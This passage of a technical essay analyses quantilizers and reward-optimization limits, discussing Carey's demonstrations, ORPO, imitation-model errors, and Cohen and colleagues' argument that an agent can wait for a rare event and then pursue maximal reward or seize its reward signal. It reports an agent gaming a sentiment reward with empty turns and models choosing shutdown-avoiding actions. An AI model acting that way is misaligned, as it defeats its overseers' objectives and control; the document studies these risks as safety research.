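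To limit occupancy divergence, the ORPO algorithm trains a second network to distinguish the current policy's states and actions from those of the reference policy. The network's output estimates the logarithm of the occupancy ratio. ORPO subtracts a penalty based on this estimate from the proxy reward, updates the policy, and repeats.

The next table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands. The occupancy columns show the better of two versions, one based on states alone and one on states with actions.

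| | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without a limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Step-by-step KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Step-by-step χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −10.24 | −48.9 | – | 7.07 |
| Occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
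| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The case for occupancy limits is strongest in the insulin simulation. Step-by-step limits did no better there than the reference policy, while occupancy limits closed most of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation they closed less than a quarter of it. The evidence for χ² over KL is weaker. It clearly did better only with the tomatoes, and KL had the higher median in the pandemic simulation. (A policy trained on the true reward isn't a strict upper limit, as the tomato results show, because training doesn't always find the best policy.)

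For the chatbots, GPT-4o mini also compared responses with those of the reference model. The median win rate was 52.8% for χ² and 51.5% for KL. The five χ² runs all fell between 52% and 54%, but one KL run won only 12% of the time, so χ² improved reliability more noticeably than it improved the median win rate. The "true" reward in this test is a learned model, and the researchers found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

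They chose each penalty weight using the true reward, which designers can't do in practice. The results depended heavily on the weight. In the traffic simulation, the best weight for χ² on states and actions gave a median of −1.15, while a quarter of that weight gave −54.35. With insulin, five times the best weight gave −113.3, well below the reference policy, although in theory a stronger penalty should only bring the system closer to imitating that policy.

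In the full results, the best weight for the occupancy χ² penalty was a fifth of the proxy's standard deviation in all four simulations, which is the weight the theorem gives for a correlation of 0.98. Designers can estimate the proxy's standard deviation without seeing the true reward, so a rule like this might work elsewhere, but four simulations aren't much evidence for it.

The algorithm also departs from the theorem to keep training stable. It caps the penalty for any one state and action, and drops the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating χ². Training failed without the cap. States that are extremely rare under the reference policy therefore receive a smaller penalty than the theorem requires, even though a proxy is least trustworthy in those states.

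### Human-like steps in an inhuman plan

The three-move plan illustrates, on a small scale, a general objection to quantilizing human behaviour. A system that predicts consequences much better than people do could use only moves that people often make and still steer towards an outcome no person would have aimed for. Someone checking the moves one by one would see nothing strange. If the proxy assigns that outcome a high enough value, the system will rank every move along the way by how well it leads there.

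Quantilizing whole policies answers this objection, because an outcome that humans almost never bring about then stays unlikely. But as the run of 100 decisions showed, the system may gain very little from each decision in a long task.

Another reply keeps the steps short and changes how the system ranks them. The system looks for a short series of moves after which a human would estimate a high chance of eventual success, instead of using its own forecast of the distant future. In chess, it would repeatedly steer towards positions that its user considers good but would need luck to reach alone. It would play much better than the user and worse than an unrestricted engine, and it would have no long-term goal of its own for the moves to serve.

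This relies heavily on the human's estimates. Chess engines beat people partly by making moves that people misjudge. People can also like a strong move for the wrong reason, so the user may not understand a large share of the moves that they and the engine both rate highly. The user can still reasonably trust such a move after learning how the system found it, for instance by exhaustive search, but what the user sees has to include that information.

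The estimates can also be wrong because the system's moves have misled the person who makes them. Suppose that in each short interval, ordinary human behaviour has a 0.1% chance of producing a badly misleading estimate. A 0.1-quantilizer raises this to at most 1%. Over 100 intervals, the chance of at least one such estimate is 9.5% for human behaviour and could be as high as 63% for the quantilizer. The risk at first grows roughly in proportion to the number of intervals, which is far better than if it were multiplied by ten at each interval.

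But this calculation assumes the chance stays at 0.1% under human behaviour in every situation the system reaches. An early interval could leave the user tired, dependent on the system's explanations, or in a position too complicated to judge, and ordinary moves from there might mislead them much more often. Unless the user notices the problem and lowers their estimate, the ranking gives the system no reason to avoid such situations.

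## Where a human-like reference distribution can come from

The examples so far have assumed probabilities for human actions, such as a 10% chance that a human makes each move of a plan. Designers need a source for these probabilities, and the phrase "what a human would do" leaves most of the choices open.

### Which people, and under what conditions

Suppose a firm employs 100 traders and E is a reckless trade. One trader makes it in 10% of decisions and the other 99 never do. Across the firm, E has a probability of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, as in the five-action example. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore takes it 1% of the time. The quantilizer never takes E if the designers leave the reckless trader out, but always takes it if they record only that trader, because E then makes up the entire top tenth of the distribution.

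Selecting from a mixed group also selects among the people in it. In a run of 100 decisions, the reckless trader almost always makes the trade at least once, so that trader's runs score highest. Those runs are 1% of the firm's runs, so a 0.01-quantilizer that ranks whole runs would copy the reckless trader almost exactly. But excluding such people isn't always right, since E could be a brilliant idea that only one trader has.

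The traders' tools also affect γ. If the traders always follow the advice of software that searches for the highest-scoring trade, γ gives E a probability of 1 even though a human makes every decision. Instructions can have a similar but milder effect. Traders who earn a bonus on the proxy score have a reason to look for its errors, so actions like E become more common in γ. The designers should therefore ask for demonstrations of what they actually want and, if they can, hide the proxy from the traders.

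The system also needs the information that the people had. Suppose the traders buy a certain share 5% of the time, but only after a phone call that the system can't hear. The purchase looks fairly common in the record, so the quantilizer will make it whenever the proxy ranks it highly, even on days when no trader would have. Giving traders more time to decide has mixed effects, because with a whole day they make fewer careless mistakes but also find more unusual trades.

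Some things are hard for people to demonstrate, whatever instructions they are given. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, point out that people showing a robot a task may neglect some feature of it because they have too much to think about or because the movement is physically difficult. Their method looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people keep the features they attend to fairly constant. The robot then explains which features it is uncertain about and asks for demonstrations of those. The method recovered the intended reward significantly better than random requests did.

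A quantilizer is most likely to go wrong on features that vary across the reference distribution γ, because it can only select among the variations γ contains. But low variation doesn't prove that the demonstrators got a feature right. They may all do the same movement badly because it is difficult.

### Keystrokes, plans and policies

The designers also have to decide what counts as an action, such as a keystroke or a whole message, because quantilizing at different levels gives different results. If the system quantilizes each keystroke, the probability ratios multiply, as they did in the three-move plan. This happens even though a human reference distribution is consistent across levels, because the probability of a message is the sum of the probabilities of the keystroke sequences that produce it.

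Ranking only broad plans carries the opposite risk, because somebody or something still has to fill in the details. The probability ratio of a complete course of action is

(ratio of the plan) × (ratio of the details, given the plan).

A 0.1-quantilizer limits the first factor to 10. The second factor is 1 if the system fills in the details exactly as a human would, but has no fixed limit if the system optimizes them.

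Suppose D is the plan to write to a client, and humans word the message in 1,000 equally likely ways, one of which is a lie that wins the contract. Humans send the lie with probability 0.000049. The 0.1-quantilizer chooses D with probability 0.49, so if it then samples the wording as humans would, it sends the lie with probability 0.00049. If it chooses D and then takes the highest-scoring wording, it sends the lie with probability 0.49, 10,000 times the human rate.

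### Why a uniform distribution isn't neutral

Designers could avoid questions about humans by giving every action the same probability. But the result then depends on how they list the actions. The next table splits one of the five actions into 1,000 variants with equal scores, without changing what the system can do.

| List of actions | Total probability of E under uniform γ | Chance of E, q = 0.1 | Expected proxy, q = 0.1 |
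|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.20 | 1 | 100 |
| A in 1,000 variants | 0.001 | 0.01 | 2.06 |
| E in 1,000 variants | 0.996 | 1 | 100 |

In the last row, even a system that copies γ takes E 99.6% of the time. A human reference distribution doesn't have this problem, as the routine message with 1,000 wordings showed.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives an example where grouping actions by their results helps. An agent has n actions. One leads to a state with an accurate reward just below 1, and all the others lead to a single state with a false reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Sampling uniformly over actions reaches the state with the accurate reward with probability 1/n, while sampling uniformly over the two states reaches it with probability 1/2. When n is large, agents that use common methods of randomizing actions spend most of their time in the state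 with the false reward.

Another non-human default gives a computer program of n bits a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs are more likely. A quantilizer with q equal to one in a million can then concentrate on any program of up to about 20 bits, which makes it roughly as powerful as an optimizer that searches all programs of that length. This length is one way to measure how hard the quantilizer optimizes. But a short program can still be harmful, so program length gives no reason to trust the proxy.

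### When a model predicts one person too well

Suppose the designers train a model to predict what one trusted person will do. A very good model may leave the quantilizer with almost nothing to select from. With enough information about the person and the situation, the model might assign one action a probability of 0.999 and divide the other 0.001 among all the alternatives.

If the model predicts that the person will take action A with probability 1 − ε, a q-quantilizer does something else with probability at most ε/q. When ε = 0.001, a 0.1-quantilizer takes A at least 99% of the time. A 0.001-quantilizer could avoid A completely, but it would then choose only from the 0.1% of probability that the model gave to other actions. If the person would certainly have chosen A, that 0.1% reflects the model's mistakes instead of the person's habits.

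One way to restore some variety starts from the fact that people often fail to take a plan only because they didn't think of it. The designers could ask the model what the person would do in many slightly different circumstances, such as with the options in another order, in a slightly colder room, or just after hearing a random word. Averaging over these circumstances gives

γ(a) = Σ p(w) × (probability that the person chooses a in circumstance w),

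where the designers choose the weights p(w).

This is reasonable for choices that depend on passing thoughts, but the weights now determine how common E is. Suppose the person takes E 10% of the time when exhausted and never otherwise. A weight of 1% on exhaustion makes γ(E) 0.001. A weight of 10% makes it 0.01, and the 0.1-quantilizer then takes E in a tenth of its decisions. Selection can also favour the circumstances in which the person chooses badly. A circumstance can be up to 1/q times as common among the cases that produced the selected actions as it was in γ, so a 0.1-quantilizer might select only actions from the tenth of cases in which the person was most confused.

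The designers also have to hold fixed any facts relevant to the decision. They can vary a doctor's mood, but varying the patient's weight would produce doses suited to a different patient. If varying the irrelevant facts never changes the person's choice, γ stays concentrated and the quantilizer imitates the person, which is probably the right result.

The person could instead randomize on purpose, by listing ten acceptable plans and rolling a ten-sided die. The die is necessary because people who try to be unpredictable tend to fall into patterns. The model can't predict the roll, so it assigns each plan a probability of 0.1, and a 0.1-quantilizer always takes the best-scoring plan on the list. If one list in a hundred contains E, the quantilizer takes E in 1% of decisions, ten times as often as the die would.

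This has the advantage that a person has considered every option, but it limits how far the system can select. A q of one in a million would need a million plans. The person could generate that many by rolling dice for each part of a plan, but nobody would have checked the combinations. People also don't normally choose plans this way, so evidence that ordinary human behaviour is mostly harmless applies less to this version of γ.

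A third proposal bases the reference distribution on impact instead of human behavior, making higher-impact actions less likely. Impact could be how much an action changes the system's ability to achieve various other goals. Suppose the impacts of A to E are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and each unit of impact halves an action's weight. Then γ(E) is about 0.0005, and a 0.1-quantilizer takes E about 0.5% of the time. Under the average-cost assumption, an action's hidden cost can now double with each unit of impact, from 1.9 for A to 1,921 for E.

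The designers no longer need a model of a human, but they have to trust the impact measure. If the measure misses E's harm, so that E's measured impact is 0, γ(E) rises to 0.35 and the quantilizer always chooses E. The weights also still depend on the list of actions. If E comes in 1,000 variants with an impact of 10 each, their total probability is 0.34, and the quantilizer again always chooses one of them.

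### Carey's tests on human demonstrations

Recorded behaviour avoids the problem of the over-accurate model because people's attempts at a task vary. In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on recorded human play in three simulated tasks.

| | Mountain Car | Hopper | Video Pinball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive a car out of a valley | Make a one-legged robot hop forward | Play pinball |
| True reward | −1 for each time step | 1 plus forward movement for each time step | Score, minus a penalty for keeping the ball between two bumpers |
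| Proxy | Position to the right, at each time step | Average forward lean of the ankle | Score |
| Demonstrations | 901 | 3,835 | 380 |
| Players | The experimenter | Carey and a student volunteer | Players in a public dataset |
| Result of optimizing the proxy | The car stays on the right-hand hill and never finishes | The robot leans forward and falls over | The ball bounces between the bumpers indefinitely |

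(The figures for the two Hopper players, 1,462 and 2,273, add up to 3,735, so one of the published numbers is wrong.)

For each task, Carey ranked whole demonstrations by total proxy reward and kept the top fraction q. Carey then trained a neural network on these to predict the demonstrator's next action from the current situation, a method called *behavioural cloning*. The published results cover q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs per setting. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

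The reinforcement learning agents reached high proxy scores but low true rewards, and the quantilizers earned more true reward than they did in all three tasks. In Hopper, q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation, while larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey's claim in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong.

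Hopper probably suited the method because demonstrations with more forward lean tended to have a higher true reward, so ranking by lean selected better hops. Quantilizing has a guarantee in Video Pinball, where the true reward differs from the proxy only by a penalty, but not in Mountain Car or Hopper, where the proxy can also greatly underestimate the true reward.

Yet in Video Pinball, lowering q didn't consistently raise even the proxy score. An exact quantilizer's expected proxy score never falls as q falls, so the networks probably didn't copy the selected games well. At q = 0.01, a network had only about four games to learn from. High pinball scores may also depend heavily on luck, which a network can't copy.

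### What copying adds to the error

Carey notes that the quantilizers had only a sample of demonstrations from γ, and that the networks only approximated the selected part of it. The effect of having only a sample is easier to analyze than the effect of the approximation.

Let γ̂(a) be the share of recorded demonstrations in which people took action a. A quantilizer that works directly from the record takes action a with probability at most γ̂(a)/q. The average of γ̂(a) over all the records the designers might have collected is γ(a), so the usual cap of γ(a)/q still holds on average.

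But the designers deploy a system based on only one record. If E has a probability of 0.001, a record of 380 demonstrations has a 68% chance of containing no E, in which case the system never takes it. The record has a 26% chance of containing exactly one E, in which case a 0.01-quantilizer takes E in about 26% of its decisions for as long as it runs. If it sampled from γ itself, it would take E in 10% of them.

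Behavioural cloning can do more damage, because the network may do things that no demonstrator did. The 1/q guarantee doesn't limit the harm from actions outside the support of γ, so even a small copying error can make it fail. If a network departs from the demonstrated behaviour in 1% of steps, about 87% of 200-step runs contain at least one departure, and after each one the network may face situations that no demonstration covers. Lowering q selects demonstrations with higher proxy scores but leaves fewer to train on, which makes these errors more likely.

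In Hopper, Carey's method also departed from quantilizing by averaging the predicted movements instead of sampling one. Separate networks predicted the movement of each of the three joints, and the robot moved each joint by the average of its predicted movements. If half the demonstrations push a joint forward and half push it back, the average keeps it still, which no demonstration did. Because the policy no longer randomizes, it also loses the cap on how much more likely an action can be than under the reference distribution.

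*Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) reduces the role of luck by filtering on each action's estimated long-run reward instead of on the final score. The method learns these estimates, then imitates only the recorded actions that reach a chosen quantile for their situation, such as the top 10%. However, it filters every step separately, so the probability ratios can multiply over a run. The benchmark it uses also has no deliberate gap between the proxy and the true reward.

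*Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) tests how much a method for producing human-like agents depends on the amount and quality of its demonstrations. ("Quantization" here is unrelated to quantilizing.) In a door-opening task, the distance between the agent's path and human paths was 302 with all the demonstrations, 277 with a random half, 350 with a random quarter, and 414 with the lowest-scoring quarter. By this measure, halving the data did not make the agent less human-like, but cutting it to a quarter did, especially when the remaining demonstrations were the lowest-scoring ones.

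The way training software weights demonstrations also affects γ. Counting every recorded moment equally gives slow demonstrators more influence than fast ones. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) compares the default sampling of a robot-learning package with a version that gives each demonstration equal weight. The experiment trained 576 policies on demonstrations from better operators, worse operators or an even mixture, at eight dataset sizes. Under both weightings, results seemed to improve more slowly with extra data when the demonstrations included some from worse operators. But all the uncertainty intervals for this difference included zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that the difference is real.

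None of these three studies uses a deliberately faulty proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues did use such proxies, but their traffic simulation used modelled drivers rather than recordings of real ones. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply to a reader of the newsletter from the research organization Forethought.

### Sampling over states instead of human actions

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* uses a reference distribution that isn't based on human behavior. An agent can visit N states, of which at most m have a false reward, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent moves at random until it has visited every state. It then picks uniformly at random from the states with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays.

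In the worst case, all m false states are on this list and are worth 0, while the other states on it are worth δ. The paper also assumes that at most a fraction δ of the states have a reward below δ, for every δ. The list then contains at least (1 − δ)N states, so the agent's expected true reward per step is at least

δ × (1 − m/((1 − δ)N)).

This expression is highest when δ = 1 − √(m/N), where it equals (1 − √(m/N))². Since no agent can earn more than 1 per step, the long-run *regret*, or the shortfall compared with an agent that knows the true rewards, is at most

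1 − (1 − √(m/N))².

If one state in a thousand is false, the best δ is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06.

The bound is a version of the 1/q guarantee. The reference distribution is uniform over states, and the average overestimate under it is at most m/N. With the best δ, the agent keeps at least a fraction √(m/N) of the states, so its expected overestimate is at most m/N divided by √(m/N), which is √(m/N).

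The theorem needs strong assumptions about the environment as well as the limit on false states. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other and to stay in any state, which the paper concedes is usually untrue outside toy problems. At least half the states must also be worth 0.5 or more. And the agent visits every state before it starts to quantilize, so it does every harmful thing at least once. This doesn't affect the long-run average, because the assumptions rule out permanent damage, but in the real world the exploration could be the most dangerous part.

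The paper's experiment on a grid of 25 tiles violates the assumption about high rewards, since most tiles give a reward of only 0.1. The next table shows the average true reward. The second column is what an agent would get by choosing evenly among the goal tiles (0.9 each) and the one false tile (0). The last column is the result for the better of the two standard learning algorithms.

| Goal tiles | Even choice | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Standard algorithm |
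|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.074 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.111 |

All three values of δ exclude the empty tiles and leave the same list, so they should give the same result, and they roughly do with two or four goal tiles. With one goal tile, the results for δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.8 are too far below 0.45 to be due to chance, so the agent in the experiment can't have chosen evenly between the two tiles. The theoretically recommended value, 0.8, gave the worst result there, barely better than a standard algorithm's.

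If the agent can't earn a high reward by staying in one place, it has to choose among policies. The paper's method is to find policies that earn their rewards in separate groups of states, and to make a policy more likely the larger its group. Sampling evenly among high-scoring policies would not help, because many routes may lead to the same false state, and each route counts as another policy. The method still gives a bound, but a weak one when the agent spends much of its time travelling between rewards. The paper describes the method as unsuitable for practical use because of the data and computation it needs.

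Sampling over states also depends on how the designers describe them. Suppose a broken sensor produces 24 different garbled readings on the false tile, and the agent treats each as a separate state. Then 24 of the 48 states are false, instead of 1 of 25, and the bound on regret rises from 0.36 to 0.91.

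## When the reference is a learned model of human behaviour

Nobody can write down the true probabilities of human actions, so designers who want γ to be human behaviour will in practice train an *imitation model* to predict it. The quantilizer then samples from the model, but the evidence that harm is rare comes from real people, so the guarantee also depends on what errors the model makes.

### How the model's errors enter the guarantee

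Write γ(a) for the probability that a human takes action a, and G(a) for the imitation model's estimate of it. The quantilizer samples from G, so the earlier proof now gives Q(a) ≤ G(a)/q. The designers' assumption still concerns humans: Σ γ(a)C(a) ≤ 1. Multiplying and dividing by γ(a) connects the two:

Q(a) ≤ (1/q) × [G(a)/γ(a)] × γ(a).

If L is the largest value of G(a)/γ(a), the expected hidden cost is at most L/q. In the five-action example, suppose the model gives E a probability of 0.003 instead of 0.001. A 0.1-quantilizer then takes E 3% of the time instead of 1%. If E has a hidden cost of 1,000, the expected hidden cost rises from 10 to 30.

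The bound weakens only where the model overestimates a probability. If the model gives E too little probability, the quantilizer takes E less often, which is a loss only if E was a good idea. But if the model gives any probability to an action that no human would take, L is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

### Why training hardly limits the worst error

Developers train an imitation model to maximise the average log-probability it gives to recorded human actions. Suppose a model gives probability 0.001 to F, a harmful action that no human would take, and is otherwise perfect, so it multiplies every true human probability by 0.999. Its average log-probability is lower than a perfect model's by −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the proxy ranks F first, a 0.1-quantilizer takes F 1% of the time and a 0.001-quantilizer takes it every time.

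As with rare disasters in a sample from γ, recorded decisions reveal the mistake only slowly. Good training does limit how much probability the model gives to actions that humans never take. If its average log-likelihood is within κ of the best possible, those actions get a total probability of at most κ, so a q-quantilizer takes one of them with probability at most κ/q. But designers can't observe κ, because they don't know how much of the model's remaining error is due to human unpredictability. The shortfall also adds up over long outputs. An average of 0.001 nats per token comes to 0.5 nats over 500 tokens, at which point the model could give up to 39% of its probability to texts that no human would write.

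### A Bayesian imitator in a new situation

More data shrinks κ in situations that people often face. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that more data helps very little in new situations. The paper studies KL-limited reinforcement learning rather than quantilizers, but both methods use a reference distribution that is only a model of the people the designers trust.

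The argument concerns a *Bayesian imitator*, a predictor that holds many hypotheses about how the human chooses, reweights them as it observes the human, and predicts with their weighted average. In the paper, the hypotheses are computer programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and it is an ideal that no computer can run.

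Any program that describes the human well can be modified to behave identically until some event first happens, and from then on to search for a policy with a near-maximal score. Suppose this modification takes Δ extra bits, which describe the event, the objective, the search procedure and how good a policy to look for. The modified program's initial weight is then at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Both programs make the same predictions until the event happens, so observing the human before the event can't change this ratio. When the event happens, the imitator follows the near-maximal policy with probability at least about 2^−Δ.

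The theorem shows that an agent can wait for the event and then pursue a near-maximal score from then on, with a total KL divergence of about Δ bits, even if the humans would never act that way. An event can be new and still be simple to describe, such as the calendar reaching a particular year. More data only removes some of the simple events from those that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

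How much this matters for a quantilizer depends on Δ. If the extra program takes 100 bytes, Δ is 800 bits and the KL divergence is about 555 nats. An agent that writes a million tokens could reach that total while averaging less than 0.001 nats per token. A quantilizer that ranks whole courses of action would need a q of about 10⁻²⁴¹ to follow the policy every time, so it could not do this with any realistic q. But a system that quantilizes each decision separately, with q = 0.1, could reach the same probability ratio in 241 decisions. A language model that has already learned what planning is might also need far fewer than 800 bits.

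The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but training might not find it. The theorem is also a warning only if near-maximal scores are bad. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent clever enough to take control of its reward signal and set it permanently to the maximum.

### An agent that learned to say nothing

An experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The unmodified model served as the reference and also played a student, while an agent trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. After each of the student's replies, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a separate sentiment model rated the reply. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

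The usual per-token penalty didn't work. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer affected its behaviour, and with a stronger penalty it never learned anything. So the researchers built a network whose total KL divergence from the reference over a conversation could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, but discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

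An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. The agents allowed 20 nats of KL divergence from the reference model learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing back, and the conversation filled with empty turns. They also removed the blank lines between turns to fit in more rewards. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, because after several silences the reference model predicts another. The agents allowed 10 nats produced the same pattern only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts.

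| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference against 10 nats | 84.7% to 15.3% | 71.0% to 29.0% |
| Reference against 20 nats | 88.7% to 11.3% | 96.0% to 4.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% to 17.7% | 85.7% to 14.3% |

Making the conversations longer with the same total budget lowers the average divergence per token, but empty turns stayed as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Developers should therefore watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

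Ten nats corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They infer that the agent is further from real conversations than from the model. This is a judgment, since nobody counted such conversations. Web text may contain plenty of broken transcripts and empty templates, in which case the model predicted its training text correctly and the mistake was to treat that text as human conversation. A quantilizer would have the same problem whether the mistake was in the model's predictions or in the choice of text.

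The experiment tests only part of the theory. The theorem relies on optimal policies being simple, but silence is simple for reasons other than being optimal. The experiment still supports the claim that an agent can incur only a small penalty while steering an imitation model into simple behaviour that people rarely show.

### Asking a human when the hypotheses disagree

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to replace the weighted average with a minimum. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already described an imitator that does this:

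1. Rank the hypotheses by their current weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those above it.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, ask the human to choose.

If the true description of the human is among the kept hypotheses, G(a) cannot exceed γ(a) for any action a. The ratio G(a)/γ(a) is then at most 1, so a quantilizer that samples from G regains its original 1/q guarantee.

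Suppose two hypotheses remain about the five actions. One gives the usual probabilities, and the other gives 0.50 to A, 0.30 to B, 0.10 to C, 0.10 to D and 0 to E. The minimums for the five actions are 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.049 and 0, which add up to 0.949, so the imitator asks the human the remaining 5.1% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer needs only the best 0.1 of this probability. It takes D with probability 0.49 and C with probability 0.51, and has to ask only when the minimums total less than 0.1. However, it never takes E, even if E is very good and the hypothesis that allows it is true.

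Its other costs are harder to judge. Let w be the initial weight of the true hypothesis. The chance that this hypothesis is always among those kept is at least 1 − α/w, so α has to be well below w, which the designers can only guess. But a small α keeps more hypotheses and leads to more questions. For n possible actions, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the asking probabilities, summed over the system's whole life, have an expected total of at most

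n × (24/w + 12)/α³.

With five actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the bound is about 10¹⁶, so the system could ask at every step for 10¹⁶ steps without violating it. The bound also allows the system to keep asking forever. For example, if the system asks with probability 1/√t at step t, the sum of the cubed probabilities is finite, and it asks about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

A toy simulation went much better than this. A travel agent picks restaurants for three clients by choosing four yes-or-no features at random, with probabilities suited to each client. A client leaves if the choices clearly don't match those probabilities. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the travel agent an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Only about three-eighths of the steps called for a restaurant, so it asked on about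 4% of those steps.

In the simulation, one of the hypotheses was exactly right. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the need for an exactly correct hypothesis a main weakness of their results, because any program that describes a person will be wrong somewhere. Nobody knows how to run the method with anything like a large language model, either. Several separately trained models could stand in for the hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that where a mistake could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility.

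*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) gives a rule for combining a small group of k models when the designers believe at least s of them are safe. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. To decide whether to accept the output, it looks at the probability each of the k models gives that output. It accepts with probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k. After R rejections it returns nothing. In each round, the chance of returning a particular output is the average of its s lowest probabilities, which is no higher than its average probability under the safe models. Over R rounds, the chance is therefore at most R times that safe average. The designers don't need to know which models are safe. But the rule doesn't protect against a fault that every model learned from the same web text.

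### Prompting a language model for a good person

A pretrained language model is the easiest imitation model to obtain. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes telling one that it is a good person who wants to accomplish a certain task, then asking for that person's plan. But the model may write as someone who only believes they are good. And since a random good person can't do very much, the designers will be tempted to ask for an extremely capable one. An extremely capable biologist, for example, might invent something wonderful that also makes engineered pandemics more likely.

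Prompting the model to imitate a particular kind of person is already a form of selection. If a fraction c of ordinary human text fits the prompt's description, conditioning on it can make an action up to 1/c times as likely, and quantilizing can then multiply this by up to 1/q. For example, asking for the most capable 1% of people and taking the top tenth of their plans can make an action up to 1,000 times as likely as it is among ordinary people, although quantilizing alone would allow only a factor of 10. Evidence that ordinary people seldom cause disasters therefore has to show that the risk would be acceptable even if it were 1,000 times as high.

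As q falls, the sample may come from a better biologist than any alive, or from a living biologist on their best day. The greatest worry raised in the post is that it could come from a deceptive AI posing as a good biologist, because the model was also trained on text about such AIs. Evidence about human behaviour doesn't apply to such a character. Suppose it writes one in 100,000 of the model's answers, all with very high scores. A 0.1-quantilizer would pick one of these answers once in 10,000 decisions, and a 0.0001-quantilizer would pick one once in 10 decisions.

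The post concludes that quantilizing adds little to a language model, because any power it adds brings about as much extra danger. A commenter replies that quantilizing should be compared with maximizing a score, and that the safety of the original training text matters more than the filter. Another commenter suggests asking the model to act as only a fairly good biologist, while repeatedly training it on its own scored outputs so that its idea of "fairly good" slowly improves. This might avoid a sudden jump to a non-human character. But the post's author thinks it quite possible that a continuous path leads from an average human to a dangerous model. The ratios multiply here too, so ten rounds that each keep the better half of the outputs can make an output up to 1,024 times as likely as it was at the start.

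### Text by AI systems and text about them

If a fraction f of the training text comes from AI systems, up to f/q of a quantilizer's outputs can come from that part of the distribution. If f and q are both 5%, all of them could. This is most likely if the AI text scores well on the proxy. There is some reason to expect that, because developers train chatbots to score well on learned reward models, so chatbot text may already contain the errors that a similar proxy rewards.

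Text about AI systems can also change what a model predicts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant, described situations to it, and offered it two actions, one of which served goals such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The table shows how often the models chose that action before any further training.

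| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added on AI that behaves badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added on AI that behaves well | 9% | 6% |

Language models wrote the added documents, which covered the same scenarios as the article questions. None of these documents covered the textbook questions, so memorized answers can't explain the fall from 40% to 6%. The harmful effect didn't carry over in the same way.

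The results were less simple after the models were trained to be useful assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained with extra examples of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

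These questions measure the models' predictions about an AI assistant, but a quantilizer's designers would want predictions about a human. The effect could be much smaller for humans. Still, changing 1% of the text altered the probability of a choice by a factor of five, and an error of that size in G(a)/γ(a) would make the quantilizer's bound five times weaker.

### How well models match the spread of human choices

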